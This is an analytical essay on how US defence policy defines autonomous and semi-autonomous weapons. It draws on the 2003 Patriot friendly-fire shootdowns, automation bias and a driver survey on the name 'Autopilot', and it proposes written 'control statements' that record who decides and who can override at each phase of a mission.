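Tan calls the Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. That seems too cautious for the Harpy's usual job, since "enemy radars" is a general class of target and no operator picks one out. But a crew could also launch a Harpy at one known radar in an area with no others. That launch would be much like the missile shot at a lone warship, and the crew would have a good case for calling the Harpy semi-autonomous in that use.

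According to a 2021 United Nations report, Libyan government forces may have used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between the drone and its operator. Some analysts concluded that the Kargu-2 was fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out strike missions.

The missing link does little to show whether the attack was semi-autonomous or autonomous. It would be semi-autonomous if an operator picked a convoy and launched a drone that homed in on it alone, and autonomous if the operator sent the drone to attack any vehicle on a certain road. An engineer could learn from the wreckage what the drone was able to do, but would also need the operator's orders or the drone's data to know how it was used. A US Senate committee has proposed that American weapons keep records of their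 target selection data and logic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Those records could settle such a dispute if the weapon sent them before it exploded.

### The update that was due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on AI in national security. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that.

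As of 6 December 2026, there was no sign that the Pentagon had published the update, and no public evidence of what it might change. The public text is still the one from 2023. The Pentagon could have issued a new version without releasing it. It must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may know before the public does. The Pentagon wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach its first stage of readiness by 1 October 2027, and the milestones that Vincent reports from a 30 November memo do not include a new directive.

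Annual reviews would be much more frequent than past ones. Horowitz said the 2023 version came out when it did because the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and he called the changes relatively minor. With annual reviews, the definition could change between the first and second approvals of a weapon that took five years to develop. But Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be out of date within six months.

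The memorandum requires an update that respects the chain of command and fits the administration's wider AI policy, but it does not specifically require the Pentagon to change the definitions. The wider policy includes removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and making sure that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

These aims could conflict. In a published letter, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the Pentagon against shortening tests or limiting commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz was less concerned about the update because he expected the military to put reliability first. He still thought Congress could usefully write the human's central role into law.

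Whether a weapon can be approved also depends on how the Pentagon interprets "controllable," which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can correct a Harpy in flight if it has no link to its operator. A strict reading would make such a weapon hard to approve, but under a looser one, a software fix between missions might be enough.

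The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished in June, is more specific. It would write the senior review into law. According to the Arms Control Association, it would also require weapons to allow human supervision, give operators a way to intervene or end an attack, and include a fail-safe for manual control. NOTUS reports that the bill does not explain what human judgement would look like, but these requirements are a fairly substantial start. If Congress applied them strictly to every weapon, they would leave little room for one that searches for targets while out of contact with its operators. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check how weapons perform, but the department has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

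### Tighter definitions or a wider scope

Tan would keep the Pentagon's categories but clarify them, mainly by spelling out how tightly bound a specific target group has to be, with guidance for cases like the scattered tanks. Tan also wants the directive to explain where newer uses of AI belong, such as what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out a series of actions and propose options to commanders.

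This approach has the advantage of using terms that officials and developers already know. Clearer terms would also give contractors less freedom in how they describe their products, which Tan notes they will do in whatever words win contracts. But any precise limit would create new edge cases. For example, if a target selection expired after 20 minutes, a swarm that arrived after 19 minutes could still attack the wrong tanks.

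In their 2026 CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande say they think the Pentagon is looking for autonomy in the wrong place. The directive defines autonomous weapons by a function, selecting and engaging targets, but people usually apply the definition to the drone or missile that does the damage. Software can now combine sensor feeds, assign targets to many drones and determine when to strike. Bondar and Mande would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

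Bondar and Mande draw their evidence mainly from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine flies about 400 types of drone and uses battlefield software called Delta to track them, share live video and analyse it with AI. This shows how important the software is, but not that it already chooses targets alone. Bondar and Mande expect it to make decisions across the whole process only "eventually".

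The United States is also giving software a larger role in targeting. In March 2026 the Pentagon made the Maven Smart System, which it uses for intelligence and targeting, a formal programme. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine that could give AI a larger role in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which is based on Bloomberg's reporting.

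To see what the CSIS proposal would change, suppose a program finds a truck in a video feed, classifies it as hostile and sends its coordinates to a drone, which flies there and explodes. The directive defines an operator as a person, and no person selected the truck. If the program and the drone count as one weapon system, that system is therefore already autonomous under the current definition. Someone who looked only at the drone might call it semi-autonomous, because it flew to the coordinates it was given.

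The directive uses the definition of "weapon system" in the Pentagon's general dictionary. One of its exemptions covers networked defences in which the weapon is away from the base it protects, so its drafters evidently did not think of every weapon as a single self-contained machine. The CSIS wording may therefore only make explicit what the directive already implies about the truck. That would still be useful, because it would stop a developer from avoiding the senior review by putting the targeting software in a separate box.

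Bondar and Mande also argue more broadly that the directive should cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. This could include software that sorts photographs or schedules fuel deliveries, neither of which selects and engages targets. It might also slow fielding, which they want to speed up. Developers change software far more often than they redesign missiles, and the directive requires a new review when changes to an autonomous weapon's algorithms take it outside its earlier approval.

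Neither proposal handles software that only recommends targets well. NOTUS reports that AI systems helped troops identify likely targets in the war in Iran, and that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. That averages one every 86 seconds, though many people can work on different targets at once. Early in the war, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school that it had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. The report does not establish that AI caused the mistake. Even if software had recommended the school, the strike would have counted as semi-autonomous under both the current definition and the CSIS one as long as a person approved it, so only the general standard of appropriate human judgement would have applied.

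The two proposals are compatible. Tan accepts that autonomy may come to matter more in a network of connected systems than in any single weapon, and asks the Pentagon to take account of this. Others would replace the categories altogether, but if the Pentagon keeps them, it should probably start with Tan's clarification, because the CSIS definition also depends on what counts as selecting a target. Suppose a commander orders the software to attack "the enemy brigade", and the software spends the next two days assigning drones to vehicles as they appear. The Pentagon could agree that the software is part of the weapon and still not know whether the commander had selected the targets.

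## What goes wrong when a commander misreads what a robot will do on its own?

A commander may know a robot only from a word or two in a briefing. Annett and colleagues describe two ways those words can mislead. If a robot called "autonomous" actually depends on a link to a human, commanders may overestimate its reliability where the enemy can cut that link. They may also underestimate the chance that a "remotely operated" robot will attack without an order if it can select targets by itself.

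Both mistakes are plausible, but Annett and colleagues infer them from the meanings of the words and cite no incident or study. Better evidence comes from the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 and from a survey of American drivers. Investigators mostly blamed the Patriot shootdowns on things other than labels, but the survey shows that a name can mislead people who know nothing else about a machine.

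### Two plans that fail

Suppose a convoy must drive through a valley where the enemy often jams radios. The briefing lists an "autonomous" scout vehicle, so the commander sends it ahead and assigns the only crewed scouts to another road. The vehicle can follow a route by itself, but it needs an operator whenever it gets stuck. This happened to the Army's experimental XUV about six times per kilometre, or once every 170 metres on average. At that rate, the vehicle will probably stop soon after the jamming starts, with most of the valley still unchecked.

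The commander now has no video and no warning of an ambush. A cautious commander will hold the convoy and lose time, while one who assumes silence means the road is clear will send it in. Either way, the plan was wrong before the vehicle moved. A commander who knew about the link could have kept the crewed scouts for the valley, put up a relay drone or told the convoy to wait for a positive report. The commander also needed to know whether the vehicle would stop, turn back or drive on after losing its link, and couldn't tell that from the word "autonomous".

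Suppose a unit receives a "remotely operated" attack drone to watch a crossroads. The commander assumes it can't attack unless an operator picks a target, and so sets no boundary for attacks and lets a friendly patrol return past the crossroads. But the drone has a mode for jammed areas, in which it searches for vehicles and attacks them by itself. When the link drops, the drone switches to this mode and hits one of the patrol's trucks.

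This should be rare with American weapons, because Directive 3000.09 requires a senior review for most weapons with a mode like that. It seems more likely with a drone borrowed from an ally, or after a software update gives an old drone an ability that its name doesn't suggest. It is also harder to catch in time than the scout vehicle's stop, which still leaves the staff time to change the plan. They think the drone has become harmless when it loses its link, and may not discover their mistake until the explosion.

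### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) says that an operator must authorise each shot in the system's semi-automatic mode, while its automatic mode puts the operator on the loop.

The logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are more things in the sky to confuse with a missile. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because people could not keep up with each step of such an engagement. After the war, the Army was confident in the automatic mode and kept using it.

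In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were involved in three incidents with friendly aircraft.

| Local date | Aircraft | What happened | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March | British Tornado | Patriot classified it as a missile attacking the battery and shot it down | 2 |
| 25 March | US Air Force F-16 | Patriot's radar locked on to it, and the pilot fired at the battery | 0 |
| 2 April | US Navy F/A-18C | Patriot reported a ballistic missile, and its interceptor hit the aircraft | 1 |

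Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, so the two shootdowns made up 18 per cent of them. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, gives 25 per cent, but that includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot never fired.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to engage.

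The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without any warning in the cockpit. Coalition aircraft also answered a second, unencrypted query, but the battery did not have the codes for it. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, notes that this left the battery with only one way to identify the aircraft, and it failed. The computer's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were also very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

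The British inquiry listed "autonomous" operation of the battery as one of the causes. The inquiry meant that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. FlightGlobal (2004) likewise reported that the system was operating in "autonomous mode". A reader who knows the Pentagon's definition would probably think that Patriot had selected and attacked the Tornado by itself.

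According to the Ministry of Defence, though, the crew launched the missile. Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the use of the automatic mode, so there is some doubt about whether the crew approved the shot or just didn't stop it. The word "autonomous" doesn't settle the question, because here it referred to a radio problem.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any more missiles were fired. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

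On 2 April two F/A-18Cs were flying south after bombing Baghdad. An American early warning aircraft was tracking them as friendly, according to CNA (2018), but Patriot did not match that information to its own tracks. Patriot then reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, who coordinated the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

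CNA reports that Patriot mistook the F/A-18 for a missile. Hawley instead attributes the track to radar interference and thinks the interceptor searched for a missile that did not exist and found the aircraft. CNA also puts more weight on human error, because the operator had not examined the track before giving the order and had not been watching the information that identified the aircraft as friendly.

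Once the launchers were at ready, Patriot could fire on its own, and a person could only stop the shot. The standby procedure kept it from firing until a person acted, so the order to make the launchers ready had become the decision to fire. The director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure.

This is the closest the Patriot incidents come to the misreadings Annett and colleagues describe, because an officer expected a machine to wait for another decision and it didn't. But the word "ready" misled the people involved, because it sounds like a preparation. A better label for Patriot as a whole would not have helped, since it was the same system in both modes. The director needed to know which mode the batteries were in and what "ready" would do in that mode.

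### Labels, training or design

The Defense Science Board's official review (2005) found three main shortfalls. The electronic query system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems did not share information well, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's way of operating did not suit the war. Its protocol was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That makes sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

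These numbers help explain why the crews trusted a flawed system. If about 60 Patriot units had each seen all of those sorties once, they would have made about 2.5 million observations of friendly aircraft. The real number was lower, since no unit could see the whole theatre, but the board also put the possible observations in the millions. With 2.5 million observations, an error rate of one in a million would cause two or three dangerous mistakes. An operator could go the whole war without seeing one and reasonably conclude that the system was always right. The system had also done its main job well, since none of the nine enemy missiles caused any damage.

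But the Army had reason to know better. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of tests before the war had shown Patriot misclassifying what it tracked. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) Developers did not fully fix the problem, and training did not cover it. Pilots seem to have had a more realistic view of Patriot than its crews did. According to Ding, pilots feared flying near Patriot batteries because the radars so often locked on to their aircraft.

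The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that relied on "rote drills", and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained so poorly. Hawley adds that the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key posts, and that crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. He calls the result automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough.

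Better training would have solved only part of the problem, because Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Ding argues that even experienced crews would have had very little time and information to overrule the computer, and traces the problem to how the Pentagon buys software. Soldiers first tried the system near the end of its development, when it was too late to change the basic design. Hawley told Ding that one early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway.

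Training and design therefore deserve most of the blame. They are hard to separate, because training did not prepare operators for the job that the design gave them. The public findings give no sign that labels mattered much. The Army's crews knew that Patriot could fire automatically but not how often it mistook aircraft for missiles, and none of the autonomy scales includes an error rate.

People can lose track of who is in control even without a robot. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Ding reports that the ship's navigation system was in a backup mode that let crew at different stations take over the steering. Sailors became confused about which station controlled the thrust of each propeller. The captain had got used to this mode partly because he could not understand some of the system's automated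 functions.

### What drivers think "Autopilot" means

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, has tested more directly whether a name can mislead. In 2018 it interviewed a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers by telephone about the names of five systems that steer a car and control its speed while the driver supervises (Teoh, 2020, *What's in a name?*). Each driver answered questions about two of the names, chosen at random, so about 800 drivers were asked about each name.

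According to NOLN's *IIHS Report*, the names were Tesla's Autopilot, Audi and Acura's Traffic Jam Assist, Cadillac's Super Cruise, BMW's Driving Assistant Plus and Nissan's ProPilot Assist. The interviewers gave drivers only the names, without the brands or any other information about the systems. Of the drivers asked about "Autopilot", 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No other name got more than 33 per cent. With about 800 answers per name, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 5 points, so a gap of at least 15 points is very unlikely to be a fluke.

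Respondents were also more likely to think every other behaviour in the survey, including reading a book and texting, was all right with "Autopilot" than with any other system. Six per cent thought a nap would be all right, compared with 3 per cent for the other systems. Responses to the other four names differed much less, so the survey is better evidence about one striking name than about small differences in wording.

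Drivers may have underestimated Cadillac's Super Cruise. Digital Trends notes that it did essentially the same things as Autopilot and even allowed drivers to take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions. Yet at most a third of drivers thought this would be safe. The name "Super Cruise" may have led people to expect too little of the machine, whereas "Autopilot" led them to expect too much. Annett and colleagues fear that "remotely operated" and "autonomous" could mislead people in similar ways.

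Tesla objected that the survey did not represent the views of people who own its cars. This does limit what the survey can show about Tesla drivers, who have used the system and may have read its manual. The survey also recorded opinions about safety and did not observe anyone driving. Hiding the brands could not erase what people had already heard about Autopilot, so its fame may explain some of the effect.

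Unlike these drivers, commanders also have training, staff and technical advisers, and they can ask questions before a mission. The comparison is strongest for an officer who receives another service's robot at short notice, with little information beyond its label. An officer who has trained with the robot for months should depend much less on the label.

Neither the driver survey nor the public findings on Patriot measured how commanders interpret autonomy labels, so they don't show how often the two misreadings happen. A fairly inexpensive experiment could measure this. Researchers could give officers identical descriptions of a robot under different names, ask them to plan a mission through a jammed area, and count how many arrange a backup. A version with only the name would show how much the description helps.

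### Who gets the blame

Annett and colleagues argue that it is hard to establish who is accountable for a decision when the terms do not make clear whether a person or a machine made it. The Patriot cases show that this can be hard even when everyone knows what kind of machine they are dealing with.

US Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado shootdown. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and blames hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army taught them. His argument is a good defence of someone who trusted the system, but it doesn't fully answer CNA's point that nobody examined the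 track before the order.

Investigators look at the people who used a system more often than at the people who built it. Ding found that the official report on the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, mentions the captain more than 70 times in 153 pages and never mentions RCA, the company that developed the ship's combat system. After the McCain collision, the Navy dismissed the ship's top officers but held no one accountable for the software. A misleading label could make this worse. If the paperwork describes a drone as remotely operated, an investigation will probably start with the operator, even if the software picked the target.

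### Rules of engagement and training

Rules of engagement can give a machine more influence than they appear to. In March 2003 the rules allowed a Patriot crew to fire in self-defence at an anti-radiation missile. But the computer decided what counted as an anti-radiation missile, so when it misclassified the Tornado as one, the crew had permission to fire. The British inquiry judged that the rules were not robust enough to prevent this.

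After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, required them to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for that, so the new rule in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more ballistic missiles. The Air Force still held the authority to approve shots in 2017.

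Requiring a person's approval does not guarantee a good decision either. CNA found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In February 2010, a Predator crew watched three vehicles in Uruzgan province for hours. Analysts studying the video reported that children were present, but the warning never reached the ground troops who had to decide on an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. Knowing exactly how the Predator was controlled would not have helped, because the missing information was about the people in the vehicles.

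Overestimating a machine most clearly affects training. People often need more skill as a system becomes more automated, because they have to understand it well enough to recognise the rare occasions when it is wrong. Hawley describes a common belief that they need less. After the 1991 war, the Army cut both the training its Patriot crews received and the experience it required of them. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. A planner could correctly describe such a battery as having a human on the loop, and a commander who relied on that description would still overestimate the human's control.

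The U.S. Army reported in December 2004 that it had already improved Patriot's hardware, software and tactics. It also began training crews on situations like those of 2003 and teaching them to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training was not much longer than before, and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews were still making mistakes like those of 2003, especially when events did not follow the script.

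## What would it look like to state who holds control instead?

A control statement is a written list of the person or software that makes each decision in each phase of a mission, and anyone who can override it. For Patriot, it would include the fact that in automatic mode, a launcher at ready fires unless somebody stops it. The officer who ordered the launchers to ready in 2003 needed to know this, and no autonomy grade contains that information.

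The case for replacing "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" with statements of who is in control is strongest when two services share robots. The Navy and the Army could argue indefinitely about whether a vehicle that needs no radio is more autonomous than one that crosses rough ground well, but they have much less to argue about if the question is whether a sailor must press a button before a gun fires. An Army engineer working near a Navy crawler in the surf doesn't need to convert its autonomy level to the Army's scale if the Navy has stated in writing that nobody can stop the crawler until it leaves the water.

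People can also check a control statement. If a gun is supposed to lock three seconds after the link fails, a tester can cut the link and time it. Testers can't check whether a robot needs "some operator help" without first debating what the phrase means. Control statements also make gaps easier to find, because a blank entry under "who can override" is obvious, while the label "semi-autonomous" hides whatever its author forgot to consider.

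The loop terms also describe control, but DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, uses adaptive cruise control to show why they don't work. A driver who steers and switches the system on and off is in the loop if the loop is the whole job of driving, but on the loop if it is only the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, adds that a person counts as in the loop whether awake or asleep at the switch, and wants the Pentagon to stop using the terms.

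### Noel Sharkey's five levels

Much of the proposal goes back to Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that has called for a ban on autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, complained about the language military researchers use for robots. A defence official had said that robots don't get hungry, aren't afraid and don't forget their orders, and Sharkey replied that the same is true of a landmine and a washing machine.

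Sharkey borrowed the term "wishful mnemonics" from the AI researcher Drew McDermott, who worried that programmers would give code a name like UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understands. McDermott suggested calling the code something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone else was convinced that it understands. Sharkey mainly criticized claims that robots could be "ethical" or "humane", but "autonomous" carries a similar risk, because people also use the word for adults who run their own lives.

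At a meeting in Geneva in March 2014, Sharkey proposed grading a human's control over a weapon instead of the weapon's autonomy. According to the meeting's report, *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), Sharkey argued that this would clarify the human's role, make the chain of command transparent and make it easier to hold people accountable. *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey, 2016) makes a similar case. These reasons concern law and responsibility and do not depend on any conflict between the Navy and Army scales. Using Sharkey's idea to replace those scales goes beyond the original argument, but is a natural extension of it.

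The table compares Sharkey's 2014 verdicts with those in his later guide for diplomats, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*.

| Level | Who chooses the target and starts the attack | Verdict in 2014 | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before any attack | Acceptable in suitable conditions | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable in suitable conditions | Could be acceptable if the person really deliberates |
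| 3 | Software picks a target and a person must approve it | Could be acceptable with enough time | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto it | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software picks a target and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey adapted these levels from research on supervisory control, and they overlap with Sheridan's ten-level scale. Sharkey's levels 3 and 4 match Sheridan's 5 and 6, and Sharkey's level 5 covers Sheridan's 7 to 10. Sheridan separated those four levels by whether the computer reports afterwards, but a report made after an attack changes little for the people attacked.

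### Why approving a target may not be control

Sharkey's case against levels 3 and 4 relies on psychology. People reason quickly and automatically for routine tasks, and more slowly and deliberately for harder ones. Deliberate reasoning takes attention and memory, so stress or a rushed decision easily disrupts it, and people fall back on automatic reasoning.

Sharkey lists four problems with fast reasoning: it suppresses doubt, invents causes and intentions, favours whatever someone has suggested, and ignores missing evidence. An operator might mistake people loading muckrakes onto a truck for people loading rifles. A man firing a rifle might look like an enemy until someone checks the surroundings and finds he is shooting at a wolf that hunts his goats.

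The tendency to favour suggestions leads to automation bias, which Hawley also saw in Patriot's crews. Sharkey cites as experimental evidence a 2006 study by M. L. Cummings of an interface for allocating Tomahawk missiles and supervising them in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators at level 3 were significantly less accurate.

This is good evidence that the bias exists, but it isn't enough to rule out level 3. The operators in Cummings's study were allocating missiles, which is a different job from judging whether someone is a civilian. The finding also covers only cases where the computer was wrong, and a commander needs to know how often that happens.

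As an invented example, suppose that at level 1, people working without software judge 85 out of 100 targets correctly. At level 3, the software gets 95 right, and the operators who approve its choices catch one of its five mistakes without rejecting any correct choices. Level 3 then produces four errors and level 1 produces 15. If the unit moves somewhere the designers did not plan for, the software might get only 70 right. If the operators still catch one mistake in five, level 3 now produces 24 errors, so level 1 is better if people working without software are as accurate as before. The choice between the two levels therefore depends on how well the software works in a particular place, which an operator may have no good way of knowing.

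Sharkey could reply that average accuracy matters less than a commander's duty to judge whether each attack is necessary and whether the likely harm to civilians is acceptable. That supports requiring deliberation, but it is less clear why deliberation should be possible at level 2 and not at level 3, since a list of one target is much the same as a request for approval. Sharkey recognises part of this problem and warns that operators may simply take the top target on a ranked list.

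Another problem with level 4 is that the attack goes ahead if the human does nothing. Sharkey argues that this undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians, and cites the two fatal Patriot shootdowns (misdated to 2004) as errors caused by having to veto quickly. The F/A-18 shootdown fits this description, but the Tornado shootdown is better evidence against level 3 if, as the British inquiry found, the Patriot crew launched the missile themselves.

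Even in 2014, Sharkey allowed that some weapons with supervised autonomy might be acceptable against military objects. The examples were defences such as Phalanx and C-RAM, which shoot down incoming missiles and mortar shells. They repeat a small set of actions in fairly uncluttered surroundings while people constantly monitor them. The exception is sensible, but it means the level alone does not determine whether a weapon is acceptable.

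### A control statement for a patrol boat

Sharkey's levels cover only the choice of target and the attack, but a commander also needs to know about the rest of the mission. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2020) worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross on a broader approach, based on who exercises control, over what, when and how. A control statement can give the same details for one robot.

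In this invented example, an uncrewed boat armed with a machine gun guards the approach to an anchorage. An operator on a nearby frigate watches the boat's cameras, and the frigate's watch officer has the authority to order the operator to fire.

| Phase | Who decides | Who can override | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | Software steers within a corridor that the operator has drawn | The operator, by taking the helm | 5 seconds, or about 50 metres at 20 knots |
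| Search | Software chooses the route within a set area and points out suspicious boats | The operator, by redirecting the boat or camera | 5 seconds |
| Target selection | The watch officer, after the operator has examined the boat on video | The frigate's captain | At any time before the order to fire |
| Firing | The operator, who may fire one burst for each order | The operator or the watch officer | 2 seconds, or about 20 rounds |
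| Lost link | Software locks the gun after 3 seconds without a signal, then takes the boat to a meeting point | Nobody by radio, but a crew alongside can press a stop switch | When someone reaches the boat |

Writing the statement would also help the designers see a tradeoff that the word "semi-autonomous" would not have prompted anyone to consider. At ten rounds a second, the gun could fire about 30 rounds between the loss of the link and the moment it locks, and nobody could stop it. Engineers could shorten the delay, but then a brief radio fault might lock the gun during a fight.

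The boat is semi-autonomous under the Navy's 2007 plan, and its gun is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. A second boat could be identical except in what it does when it loses its link. It would keep chasing the target boat that the watch officer selected and fire when close enough, whereas the first boat would lock its gun. The second boat could still be semi-autonomous under the directive, like the drones in Operation Spiderweb. After a radio failure, a friendly crew could approach the first boat but should keep well away from the second, and only the last row of the table would show them the difference.

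The statement also needs to cover people who made decisions before the mission, such as whoever wrote the criteria the software uses to decide which boats are suspicious. Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles shaped the crew's decision long before they saw the Tornado. If the statement names only the operator and the watch officer, investigators will probably blame one of them. DiNapoli quotes the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for this tendency to blame the operator, the "moral crumple zone".

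Software elsewhere might also identify the suspicious boats. In a 2020 demonstration, a US Army program called Prometheus recognised threats and produced coordinates, and another called FIRESTORM matched targets with weapons. DiNapoli points out that Directive 3000.09 covers neither program because neither is a weapon. A control statement that began with the boat's own camera would also leave them out, so it should include the source of the target list.

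### Control that moves and control on paper

One objection is that control changes hands during a mission. The foreword to a US Army War College paper by Caton makes a related point, describing autonomy as a function that varies rather than a fixed property of a system. The patrol boat's statement has different entries for different phases, but control can also change hands within a phase, for example when an operator takes the helm to avoid a fishing boat.

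DiNapoli reports that software on the USS John S. McCain automatically offered the steering to other stations, and that US investigators of the ship's collision found the system's design had made the crew's errors more likely. A paper stating that "the helmsman steers" would have been wrong at the most critical moment.

A better control statement would therefore list which events can transfer control, who can trigger a transfer, and how everyone else finds out. For the patrol boat, it should also state whether the collision-avoidance software can refuse an operator's order. The statement would be longer, and its writers will still fail to foresee some combinations of events. In those cases, a display that always shows who has control would help more than a document, though it would need the same information.

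The person named as being in control may also control nothing in practice. A former C-RAM operator said the human "just presses the button" that lets the weapon track and destroy an incoming round. The operator can choose not to press it, but has very little time to decide.

Suppose fast boats approach the patrol boat at 40 knots and its cameras first identify them 2 kilometres away. They will arrive in about 97 seconds. If the operator needs 30 seconds to examine a boat and the watch officer then needs 20 seconds to decide, they have 47 seconds to spare against a single attacker. If several come at once and the operator examines them one after another, the officer makes the first decision after 50 seconds, the second after 80 and the third after 110. The third boat has arrived by then, so the statement is accurate for two attackers but misleading for three.

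The remedy is to add what the person can see, how long they need to decide and how many decisions they can handle at once. Testers can measure all of these in an exercise. They should also record how often the software is wrong, which Patriot crews did not know. If the person has less time than they need to decide, the entry under "who decides" should name the software, even if the person has a button to press.

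### Another scale, and a longer one

Sharkey's five levels are another autonomy scale, defined by what the human does. They have a better claim to a fixed order than the Navy and Army scales because they grade only one decision. But they leave out how much time and information the operator has, which can matter more than the level. The scale ranks an exhausted operator who chooses from a list of targets in ten seconds (level 2) as having more control than one who spends an hour examining a single proposed target (level 3).

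A report can state who controls a weapon without using the levels. "The watch officer selects the target after the operator has examined it on video" is clearer than "level 1", and nobody has to look it up. The levels are more useful to people who write rules for many weapons and need a short way to refer to each arrangement. A control statement doesn't provide the single grade that managers wanted from a scale, and neither does the Defense Science Board's proposal to list the functions people delegate to a machine.

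Length is a more serious problem. Nobody can study a table while boats attack at 40 knots, and a unit with 20 kinds of robot would have 20 tables. Whoever writes the statement could put the full version in planning documents and give crews a short one, such as: "Fires only on the watch officer's order. If the link drops, the gun locks and the boat leaves." This is longer than "semi-autonomous", but it includes what a nearby crew most needs to know.

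A short version of the statement brings back some of the risk of a label, because someone has to choose what to leave out. Someone also has to update the statement whenever the software or the orders change. An out-of-date statement could be more dangerous than a vague label, because people are more likely to trust something that lists exact times.

### What counts as meaningful control

A control statement records who can do what, but not whether that is enough. "Meaningful human control" is an attempt to set a minimum. *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) says the phrase originated with Article 36, the British campaign group that published the paper. The group uses it to name what growing autonomy in weapons puts at risk, and applies it to individual attacks. In an earlier paper, the group gave the example of a person who takes part in every attack without meaningful control,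 because they press a fire button whenever a light comes on and know nothing else.

States have not agreed on a definition. DiNapoli compares four proposals and adds a fifth. Scharre and Horowitz wrote theirs at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

| Proposal | What it requires | Must a person be able to intervene? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2014 | Full awareness of the target area, active thought and time to deliberate | Yes |
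| CNAS, 2015 | Informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators | No |
| Article 36, 2016 | Predictable and transparent technology, accurate information, timely judgement and accountability | Yes, at least potentially |
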